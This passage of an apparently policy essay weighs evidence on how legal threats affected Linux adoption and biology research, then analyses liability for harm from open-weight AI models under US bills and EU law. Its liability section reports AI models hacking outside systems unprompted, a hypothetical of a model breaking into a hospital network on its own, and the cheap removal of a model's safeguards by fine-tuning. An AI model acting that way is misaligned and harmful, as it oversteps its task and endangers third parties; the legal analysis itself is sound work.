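- For 2003, the figures appeared in Webster (2003), in *Linux Brightest Star in Flat Server Market*, Linux Today's *Server Growth Beats Analyst Forecast* and Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Volume Servers Shaking Up Server Market* (2004).
- For 2007, they appeared in Vaughan-Nichols, in *Linux Server Market Share Keeps Growing*, Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Server Market Continues to Grow* and Morgan (2008), in *Linux and Windows Server Sales Outpace the Market in Q4*.

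| Quarter | Revenue from Linux servers | Growth on a year earlier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2002 | About $589 million* | 41% | Proffitt |
| January–March 2003 | $583 million | 35% | Webster |
| July–September 2003 | $743 million | 49.8% | Linux Today |
| October–December 2003 | $960 million | 63.1% | Redmond Channel Partner |
| January–March 2007 | $1.6 billion | More than 10% | Vaughan-Nichols |
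| April–June 2007 | $1.8 billion | 19% | Linux Pro Magazine |
| October–December 2007 | Just over $2 billion | 11.6% | Morgan |

*Calculated from the revenue and growth rate for the same quarter of 2003.

Linux server sales more than tripled in five years, and growth sped up in the months after SCO sued IBM. Windows server revenue grew by only 16.1 percent in the last quarter of 2003. That autumn, IDC analyst Jean Bozman said of Linux servers, "It looks like people are just buying them anyway." Customers also kept buying from IBM. Gartner, which measures sales to end users, estimated that IBM's revenue from Linux systems rose from $345 million in 2002 to $552 million in 2003, according to ServerWatch's *Server Sales on the Rise*.

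Growth in Linux server sales had slowed by 2007, and it slowed further after Microsoft made its claim about 235 patents in May of that year. But the whole server market was slowing, and Linux was still growing faster than Windows, whose revenue rose by 6.9 percent in the last quarter. The sales figures show little sign that the claim had much effect.

### How both findings can be true

The SourceForge study covers a tiny part of what people did with Linux. A typical project in its SCO sample had about 136 downloads a month. If the 17 or so business programs were typical, a 34 percent loss would total fewer than 800 downloads a month across all of them. A change this small would not be visible in server revenue.

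A company that bought a Linux server from IBM or Hewlett-Packard had a rich supplier with its own reasons to defend Linux in court, but a shop that downloaded a free till program from SourceForge usually had no such supplier. The same legal claim could therefore have frightened the shop but not the larger company.

Linux was also cheap at a time when companies were short of money. IDC said in TechNewsWorld's *Linux Servers Lead Market in Worldwide Growth* that companies with tight budgets were buying low-cost servers and linking them in clusters. These savings could outweigh a legal risk that customers still took seriously.

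Nobody knows how fast Linux sales would have grown without SCO. In the surveys of 2003 and 2004, roughly one in ten respondents reported some effect on their plans. If SCO had prevented one in ten Linux server sales in the last quarter of 2003, revenue without SCO would have been about $1,067 million instead of $960 million, and growth would have been 81 percent instead of 63 percent. Linux sellers would have lost more than $100 million in three months, and the published figures would still have shown strong growth.

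Sales figures also exclude free copies, as Wheeler notes in *Why Open Source Software / Free Software (OSS/FS)?* (2002). Legal fear might even have increased revenue, if it led some companies to replace free copies with new servers from a supplier that would back them in a legal dispute.

Only the SourceForge study has a control group, but it covers few projects, whereas the sales figures cover a large market. Together they make it very unlikely that SCO stopped the spread of Linux, but they don't rule out a moderate loss, especially among users of small projects.

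### IBM's promise not to use its patents

Besides defending itself in court, IBM announced in August 2004 that it would not use its patents against the Linux kernel. In 2005 it created the Patent Commons, a collection of patents that open-source developers could use for free. *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2016) examined whether the announcement and the Patent Commons encouraged start-ups to release open-source products.

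A patent pledge directly protects developers only from the company that makes it. IBM's pledge could not stop SCO or Microsoft from suing anyone, but it could still help a start-up. The start-up could use IBM's methods instead of inventing its own, and sometimes use them to avoid someone else's patent. The pledge also put IBM's reputation at risk if it ever turned against open-source developers, and it might encourage other companies to make similar pledges.

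The study divided software into markets and counted how many of the pledged patents' claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers) applied to each. It then used press releases to count new open-source products from American start-ups. The dissertation version followed 2,054 firms from 1999 to 2009. The study compared each market with itself over time, so lasting differences between markets, such as databases and games, could not explain the result.

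A 10 percent increase in pledged claims was associated with a 1 to 3 percent increase in new open-source products from start-ups. The effect was larger in markets where new software relied heavily on earlier inventions, reaching 4 to 5.5 percent near the top of the range on this measure. It also tended to be larger where a few companies owned most of the patents. Start-ups would have the most trouble avoiding other people's patents in these markets, so the pattern supports the idea that the pledge worked by reducing legal risk.

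IBM may have pledged patents in markets that were about to grow anyway. The authors checked whether start-ups also released more proprietary products in the same markets and found no such increase. The effect also did not appear before SCO sued IBM. These checks rule out a general boom, but not an open-source boom that IBM anticipated. The authors could not separate the effect of the Patent Commons from that of IBM's other actions in the same years, such as its countersuit against SCO, so they treat the pledged patents as a measure of IBM's overall support.

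The Open Invention Network also lets its members use the patents it owns for free. Wen's dissertation found no significant link between those patents and new open-source products from start-ups. The data end in 2009, nine years before Microsoft joined the network. The study also could not have detected whether the network protected companies that already sold Linux.

### Indemnities, defence funds and signed contributions

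Customers who worried about being sued could also buy open-source software from companies such as Red Hat and Novell, which offered warranties or indemnities with their versions. Red Hat had the money to keep such a promise. According to the dissertation, it set aside $43 million to settle claims related to JBoss. The volunteers behind a small SourceForge project could not have offered similar protection.

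Wen concludes from users' reactions to the lawsuits that indemnities may be valuable to them. This is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. The SourceForge records for the SCO case end too early to show how users responded to indemnities, and they cover free downloads, which a supplier's indemnity would not normally protect. Indemnities may also have moved customers from small projects to large suppliers without changing how many people used Linux.

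A legal defence fund works like shared insurance. Supporters pay in advance, and the fund helps pay the lawyers of anyone who is sued. In 2004 Open Source Development Labs, an industry group that employed Linus Torvalds, announced such a fund for Linux users. According to the conference paper, the group's chief executive, Stuart Cohen, said that people did not want to talk about their use of Linux in case they became a target. A fund can make it harder to frighten a small user into a quick settlement, but the two users that SCO sued, AutoZone and DaimlerChrysler, could afford their own lawyers. The number of cases a fund pays for would be a poor measure of its value, because a successful fund might discourage lawsuits altogether.

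Linux had no standard record of its contributors' right to submit code, so in 2004 Torvalds proposed that developers confirm this right with every change. Under the resulting Developer Certificate of Origin, a contributor adds a line with their name and email address to the change, certifying that they wrote the code, or received it under a suitable licence, and may pass it on. Each maintainer who forwards the change adds another line, so anyone can trace the route it took.

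The certificate would have helped with the old Unix code that SGI had contributed to Linux, because the project would have known immediately whom to ask about it. It does not prove that a contributor is telling the truth, and it gives little protection against patents the contributor does not know about. But it costs almost nothing, and unlike an indemnity, it helps people who use the software for free. Nobody appears to have measured whether it made companies more willing to use Linux. Its effect would be difficult to separate from those of IBM's pledge and the first indemnities, which came in the same period.

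## How legal barriers changed who did research in biology

The SourceForge records count how often a program was downloaded but don't identify who downloaded it. Biologists are easier to track because their papers list their names, their institutions and the earlier work they used. Economists have used this information to study whether legal claims on mice and genes kept researchers away from them, and one study also examined whether newcomers were affected most.

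### DuPont's mice

In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne created a mouse in which researchers could turn on a mutation in one type of cell at a chosen stage of development. He expected laboratories all over the world to be using it soon, but it spread more slowly than that, according to Jaffe in *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*. Rajewsky had never considered patenting a mouse, but the chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two ways of engineering them: Cre-lox, which turns off a gene in chosen tissues, and the Onco method, which inserts genes that make a mouse prone to diseases such as cancer.

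DuPont's licence required researchers to report their progress every year, limited how they could share mice with colleagues and gave DuPont part of the revenue from any commercial product. Few academics or universities signed it. A researcher without a licence could engineer a new mouse, which took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents, or get one from a colleague against the university's advice. Onco mice were easier to get than Cre-lox mice. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, defied DuPont by announcing that he would distribute onco mice without a licence, though anyone who used one still risked a lawsuit.

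The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated agreements with DuPont for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and Onco mice in July 1999. The agreements let academics use the mice under a simple, free licence, and DuPont gave up its claim to revenue from their later discoveries. The Cre-lox agreement still let DuPont profit from commercial uses, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*.

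*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Researchers who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so the study compared citations to 130 such papers on DuPont's mice (28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco) with citations to 2,041 papers on mice whose legal position had not changed. Most of the mice in this control group were knock-outs, made by a method that the University of Utah had patented, though it never enforced the patent against researchers. The estimates adjust for each paper's age, its lasting popularity and the calendar year.

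Citations to DuPont's mice were 30 percent higher than if they had followed the control group, excluding the first two years, when most new projects would not yet have been published. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 47 percent. The increase was 22 percent in years three to five and 43 percent after that. This gradual growth suggests that researchers were starting new lines of work. If they had only been waiting for the agreements with their projects ready, citations should have jumped early and then levelled off.

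### How many were newcomers

Murray and colleagues then separated each paper's last author, who in biology is usually the senior scientist, by whether that person had cited a mouse before. They made the same split for institutions, journals and the keywords that an archive assigns to each paper.

| Counted in papers citing a mouse | Increase among those new to the mouse | Increase among those seen before |
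|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | 38% | 13%* |
| Institutions | 27% | 13%* |
| Journals | 38% | 20% |
| Keywords | 26% | −7.5%* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Newcomers' share of the research rose much less than their numbers did, because most users of a mouse were already new to it. Across the whole sample, about 75 percent of the senior authors who cited a mouse in a typical year had not cited it before. Applying the increases in the table to the sample averages raises this share to only about 78 percent, and the share of new institutions from about 63 to 66 percent. But by the same calculation, nearly nine in ten of the additional senior authors were newcomers.

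A laboratory that already has a mouse can keep using it, whereas a newcomer has to pay before knowing whether an untested idea will work, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains. Murray and colleagues also offer a theory of why newcomers are valuable. Suppose an academic has access to an idea but may prefer to work on something else. Let α be the chance that they take the idea's next practical step, *p* the chance that the step succeeds, Π the value of success and *w* the researcher's wage. The expected value is then

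α*p*Π − *w*

If the idea is open to others, there is a chance φ that someone else takes the step when the first researcher doesn't. The value rises to

[α + (1 − α)φ]*p*Π − *w*

For example, suppose success is worth $1 million and has a 20 percent chance, and the wage is $90,000. If α is one half and φ is 0.4, the closed project is worth $10,000 and the open one $50,000.

The evidence about newcomers is weaker than the evidence about total citations. In *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides, Aghion (2016) reports an analysis that lets DuPont's mice follow their own trend. In that analysis, new senior authors initially increase by about 12 percent and earlier ones by about 3 percent, but neither change is statistically significant. Both groups grow about 5 percent a year faster after the agreements than before. Growth among newcomers is still clear, but the gap between the groups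 is much smaller.

"New" also means only new to a particular mouse, so a famous laboratory that had worked with other mice for years would count as a newcomer. The results therefore do not show that poorer institutions gained more than rich ones. They also do not show that biologists did more research in total. Even if every extra citation had come from someone who would otherwise have used a control mouse, citations to the control mice would have fallen by only about 1 percent, too little to notice.

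In the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the engineering of new mice after patents were weakened. Weaker patents could have discouraged this work, since patents are supposed to reward invention.

### Patented discoveries and Celera's genes

A patent office often grants a patent after the inventors have published a paper on the same discovery. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, used this delay to study 169 such papers. They compared how citations changed after the grant with citations to papers from the same journal that had no patent. Citations fell by 9 to 17 percent, and the decline grew with time. A paper with 20 citations a year would lose about two or three.

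It was also larger for papers by public-sector researchers. But these researchers had made the discoveries themselves, so the result doesn't show that public-sector researchers were more easily deterred from using other people's discoveries. How the patents deterred anyone is also unclear, since few of the academic biologists whom Walsh and colleagues surveyed regularly checked for them. Perhaps some owners started asking for licences once they had a patent.

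Celera, a company that raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes, used a contract to restrict how others could use its data. When it released its draft genome in 2001, anyone could view the data online or order a free DVD after agreeing not to commercialise the data or pass them on. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish their results, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions were temporary, because by 2003 the public project had sequenced the same genes again and put them online for everyone.

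Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with 2,851 that the public project sequenced that year. From 2001 to 2009, researchers published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

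These gaps exaggerate the effect of the contract, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some genes of known medical importance first. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 papers per gene.

Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. The 2003 genes soon attracted as many papers a year as the 2002 genes. But the share that scientists had linked, at least tentatively, to a disease or other trait stayed about a year behind. From all her comparisons, Williams concludes that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent.

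Academic research suffered even though the contract allowed it. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on passing on the data meant she could not share them with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to turn their research into a product. These explanations come partly from informal conversations, and the study counted work on genes rather than the people who did it. The data may also have become easier to use once they were in a public database. As Williams acknowledges, some scientists may have studied other genes instead.

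Patents on human genes had no comparable effect, according to *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019). Sampat and Williams linked the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes could have hidden any harm the patents did. Unsuccessful applications help because someone had thought those genes worth patenting too. They also used two methods to correct for the difference in value, and both suggested that gene patents had no important effect on average, though individual patents could still have done serious harm.

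### Why gene patents mattered less

Scientists had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, so everyone who used the data had some reason to think about the terms. By contrast, a scientist could read a patented gene's sequence in a public database without contacting the patent owner or even knowing that the gene was patented.

A patent's effect on research also depends on how its owner enforces it. Utah's knock-out patent and the patents that DuPont controlled covered similar research tools, but only DuPont demanded licences from academics. The mouse study therefore mostly measures the effect of DuPont's terms and threats, not of patents as such. If few owners of gene patents pursued academics, that would help explain why Sampat and Williams found so little effect.

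Denying researchers the material may do more harm than a legal threat alone. Citations rose by 47 percent for Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, and by 27 percent for Onco mice, which the Jackson Laboratory already supplied. But the study included only 28 Cre-lox mice, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (about 17 to 84 percent for Cre-lox and 13 to 42 percent for Onco).

The two agreements also led to different kinds of research. Citations to Cre-lox mice more than doubled in basic-research journals, with no change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57 percent in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. Aghion's explanation is that academics could already do basic research with Onco mice, but applied work was risky because DuPont might later claim part of the proceeds.

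### From mice to model weights

The Cre-lox figure probably overstates what a purely legal barrier would do to AI research, because DuPont could hold back research by limiting the supply of mice. Nobody can limit the supply of an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can copy them. Onco mice are a better comparison because researchers could get them but might be sued. After the Onco agreement, the number of new senior authors rose by 31 percent and the number of earlier ones by 16 percent, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

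Celera's data were as easy to copy as model weights, and its terms resembled the custom licences that some AI developers attach to their models. A researcher who isn't sure whether such a licence lets her share a modified model with a colleague has much the same problem as the scientist with the graduate students.

Legal clarity might attract fewer newcomers in AI than it did in biology. After the NIH agreements, a laboratory could order a mouse for a small fee and start work. Even with legal clarity, a group that wants to study one of the largest open-weight models would need expensive hardware.

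The biggest difference from AI is that the biology cases concern property claims, not liability for harm. DuPont controlled the patents, so it could settle the matter for thousands of researchers by signing two agreements. An AI developer can similarly promise not to enforce its own licence. But if a modified model injures a third party, the developer cannot waive that person's right to sue.

DuPont's share of revenue was also due only if the research made money, whereas a liability claim can arise even when a project has earned nothing, which could make liability more frightening. But DuPont was a known company that was already demanding licences, while a researcher who modifies an open-weight model may never face a claim. The biology studies are therefore not enough to predict whether unclear liability would deter more or fewer people than DuPont did.

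A decline in research would also be harder to judge in AI than in biology, because the prospect of liability might stop someone from releasing a dangerous model, whereas DuPont's terms did not make any experiment safer.

### A similar measurement for AI

The closest AI equivalent would be to count how many research groups publish their first study using a particular model's weights before and after a change in the law. Someone would have to check each paper's methods for work that needs white-box access, such as activation patching or fine-tuning, because many papers cite a model without using it or only send it prompts.

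There are too few frontier-scale open-weight models to repeat the mouse study's comparison of 130 affected papers with 2,041 others. But because the same model can be used under different liability laws, economists could compare how many groups start working with it in places where the law changed and places where it did not. Suppose 100 groups a year start working with a model's weights in one country and 200 do so elsewhere. The country then passes a vague liability law, and the next year's figures are 80 and 220. If the country's figure had risen by 10 percent, as it did elsewhere, it would have been 110, so the law is associated with a fall of about 27 percent.

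Such a count could detect projects that never started, and no one would have to find the people who gave up on them. It would have to be monthly or quarterly, because a model can be out of date before a two-year publication delay has passed. It should also record how much computing power each group had, because a cut in one country's research computing could look like the effect of its liability law. It should separate groups that had never worked on any large model from those that had switched from another one. The mouse study did not make a comparable distinction.

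## Who is liable when an open-weight model causes harm

Who is liable for harm caused by an open-weight model depends mostly on long-standing negligence and product liability law, which courts have barely begun to apply to AI.

In a hypothetical case, a company (the developer) publishes the weights of a powerful model for free. A small security firm (the tuner) fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses to help break into computers, which is useful to clients who want to test their own networks. A website (the host) offers the tuned model for download. A criminal (the user) downloads it and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital loses $5 million in revenue, and a delay in treatment leaves a patient with a lasting injury.

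The user committed a crime and owes compensation for the harm. But criminals are often abroad, unidentified or penniless, so the patient and the hospital will also consider suing the developer, the tuner and the host.

### Negligence when a criminal comes in between

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so the victims would mostly rely on state tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main law governing the most advanced models until legislators regulate them more closely. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a foreseeable injury.

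The developer's best defence is probably that the user committed a deliberate crime. Courts often treat such a crime as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between someone's earlier carelessness and the harm. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate that the bombers had allegedly used. A federal appeals court rejected their claims because the company could not have foreseen that anyone would use its product this way.

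Someone whose careless act enables a crime can still be liable for the harm if the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an online investigator sold a woman's work address to a man who then killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators owe a duty of care to the people whose details they sell, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

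Like the fertiliser maker, the developer supplies a general-purpose product to strangers, but it can hardly call the tuner's change unforeseeable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. The attack is also becoming easier to foresee. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their own models hacked outside systems. Given these incidents, a court might find an AI-assisted attack on a hospital much more foreseeable than the Oklahoma City bombing.

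Besides showing that the harm was foreseeable, the patient must identify something the developer should have done differently. Better safeguards might not have helped if the tuner could remove them easily. The patient might therefore have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights at all, and a court would have to weigh the danger of the release against its benefits to other people.

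Some legal scholars think developers currently have the advantage. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, point out that a developer can argue that it gave up control of the model and so did not legally cause what others did with it. For the same reason, it can argue that it could not have built in safeguards that nobody can remove. They conclude that the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. Mackenzie Arnold warned the Senate in a statement that courts may treat criminals' changes to a model as an intervening cause. But a court could equally decide that giving up control was the careless act.

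The hospital might not recover its $5 million from the developer even if the patient won, because the economic loss doctrine generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. The developer's licence probably also disclaims all liability, as most open-source licences do. This may protect the developer from claims by the tuner, who accepted the licence, but the patient never agreed to it.

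### Are weights a product?

The patient might prefer to sue under product liability law, which in many US states does not require proof of carelessness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, defines a product as commercially distributed tangible property, but also includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Model weights are a file of numbers, so they would have to qualify under the second part of this definition.

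In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a formula that New Jersey judges used to decide which defendants to release before trial. A man released with its help had allegedly killed someone, and the victim's mother sued the foundation that created the formula. The court held that the formula was not a product, because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and it was neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a developer sued over weights it gave away would cite it.

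More recently, courts have begun to treat AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed where it concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which suggests that a company can be liable when another company builds its model into a product.

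However, the judge decided only that the case could continue, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. In December 2025 the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet decided who was liable in any of the chatbot lawsuits. Garcia's case concerned a finished app that the company ran on its own servers and could change at any time. A developer of an open-weight model might reply that it published a component and that someone else made the product.

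Free distribution may not protect a company from liability. A food maker that hands out samples is still doing business, and an AI company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services arguably is too. A hobbyist who publishes a model for fun has a much better argument that the release was not commercial.

### The tuner, the host and the bill

The tuner is easier to sue than the developer. It removed the safeguards on purpose and could have given the model only to vetted clients, an easy precaution that might have prevented the attack. The tuner could still argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause. If it had instead weakened the safeguards by accident while training the model to answer medical questions, the patient would have to show that a careful firm would have tested whether the safeguards still worked.

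The host is further from the harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their services as everyone else did. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but a host could make the same argument about a criminal who downloads a model. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could still hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, although this might discourage companies from hosting models at all.

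A host could also cite Section 230, a 1996 law that stops people from suing a website as the publisher of someone else's information. It is unclear whether weights count as information in this sense. If they are a product instead, the host might resemble a shop, and US shops are often liable for defective goods they sell. Courts have disagreed about whether this liability extends to online marketplaces. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be liable for a laptop battery sold by another company on its site, while the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Amazon was not the seller of products other companies listed there.

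States also differ on how to divide damages among several liable parties. Suppose a jury awards the patient $2 million and assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the user, 30 percent to the tuner and 10 percent to the developer. Some states would make the developer pay only its own share of $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $2 million from the developer, which would then have to recover the rest from the others. If the user is in prison and the tuner is bankrupt, the developer will probably recover nothing. A rich defendant may have a lot to lose even if it played a small part in the harm.

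### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would settle the product question by declaring AI systems products under a new federal law. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last claim requires no proof of carelessness and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the hospital might be able to claim its $5 million.

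The bill is less clear about fine-tuning. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A deployer (anyone who uses or operates the system) who made one would be liable as if it were the developer. But a change is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-weight licences usually authorise modification, and developers know that some people will remove the safeguards even if the licence forbids it. A fine-tuner's change might therefore not count as substantial, however dangerous it was. The developer would then lose this defence, and the fine-tuner might escape liability as a deployer.

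The fine-tuner could still be liable as a developer. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs an AI system, and it lists fine-tuning as part of design. A judge would have to decide whether this covers every fine-tuner, even one whose modification is not substantial.

A host that ran the model for its users would probably be a deployer, while one that only stored the files might not be. A deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or that US courts cannot reach, so an American company that ran a Chinese open-weight model might be liable for the Chinese developer's mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also make foreign developers appoint a US agent to receive legal papers, but the agent would not necessarily have any money.

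If the developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill would make each jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm" it caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each party is liable for the whole amount, so the parties would probably argue about what the provision means.

The bill would also apply to lawsuits over earlier events, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. An open-weight developer could respond only by changing future releases, because it cannot take back old ones.

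Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that the bill would be especially hard on open-source developers, who have little control over who adapts their models. This criticism is fair, but Public Knowledge overstates the burden of proof when it claims that developers would have to prove that they had used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. The bill as introduced generally requires the person suing to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, with an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs.

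### The push in autumn 2026

In September 2026, senators were discussing a broader bill that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. These provisions would regulate developers rather than give victims a right to compensation, but a developer's failure to take the required steps could become evidence against it in a negligence case.

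Other proposals would deal with liability directly. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that companies should be responsible if they make AI agents recklessly and the agents then shut down a hospital or a bank. He and Senator Chris Murphy were planning the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which developers and users could face civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. As Hawley described it, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. (Nextgov's Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as already introduced on October 1, while Hawley's own press release that day only announced it.)

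Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would therefore help the patient only if it added to existing claims instead of replacing them. For open-weight developers, their liability would depend largely on whether "reckless design" includes publishing a model whose safeguards others can remove.

The senators were mainly worried about cases where no human intends a crime. Suppose an honest company asks the model to test the company's own network, and the model breaks into the hospital's network without being told to. The developer could no longer blame a criminal, but prosecutors would also struggle. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with humans in mind. He recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths,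 and a right for victims of AI hacking to sue developers and deployers.

A week later, House Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The patient and the hospital are such third parties. These bills face strong opposition. President Trump and many Republicans want to limit regulation to compete with China, and in September the White House instead obtained what Trump called "morally binding" safety commitments from AI companies.

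The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written two model bills for state legislatures that show how much liability depends on a bill's wording. Under its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), routine fine-tuning would not relieve the developer of liability, nor would any other change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. The developer would have to prove that any exception applies. A business that hosts models for others would count as a distributor and could share the liability.

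The institute's other proposal covers only catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. According to its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer that published weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if a modified version caused them. Distributors and infrastructure providers would be exempt, so a host that could be liable for one patient's injury under the first bill would not be liable under this one even if 100 people died.

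### The European Union's new product rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. The directive expressly includes software among products and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, which settles a question American courts are still arguing about. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

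The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. The patient could claim under it, but the hospital could not use it to recover lost revenue.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model for free is probably exempt. If a company then builds the model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects.

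It is much less clear whether a large company's open-weight release is exempt. Under EU law, supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity, for example if the company collects personal data in return, and a company may publish weights to promote its paid services. The directive's preamble also describes free and open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute, including its source code. Some open-weight licences restrict these freedoms, and it is unclear what a model's source code would be, since the training data and training code usually remain private.

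The preamble adds that information, such as the mere source code of a program, is not a product. A developer might argue that weights are also just information until someone runs them with other software. The patient would reply that the weights determine almost everything the model does. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer under the directive. Where product safety law has no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The tuner certainly increased the risk. But if the developer's risk assessment had predicted that people would remove the safeguards, the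 tuner could argue that its change was not substantial, so the developer's foresight might protect the tuner, as in the AI LEAD Act.

Gomes describes a related gap in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI models in advance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on regulatory duties for it only if the modification is significant. Gomes argues that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet any threshold for significance, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone can make.

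Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability merely because a third party contributed to the harm. This weakens the developer's best defence under American law, but the patient must still show that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that people are not entitled to expect a downloadable model to resist a determined criminal.

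If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor that fails to name its supplier within a month can be liable. Online marketplaces can be similarly liable, but only if consumers might think the marketplace itself was supplying the product. These rules are designed for sales, and they are a poor fit for a site that offers free downloads.

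The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Models published before then remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But a fine-tuner who substantially modifies an old model and releases it in 2027 might count as the manufacturer of a new product.

### The European directive that never passed

The hospital would have to rely on the negligence rules of individual EU countries, as would the patient if the product rules did not apply. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

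The AI incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators demand information and impose fines, which do not compensate the person harmed.

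### Should open-weight developers have an exception?

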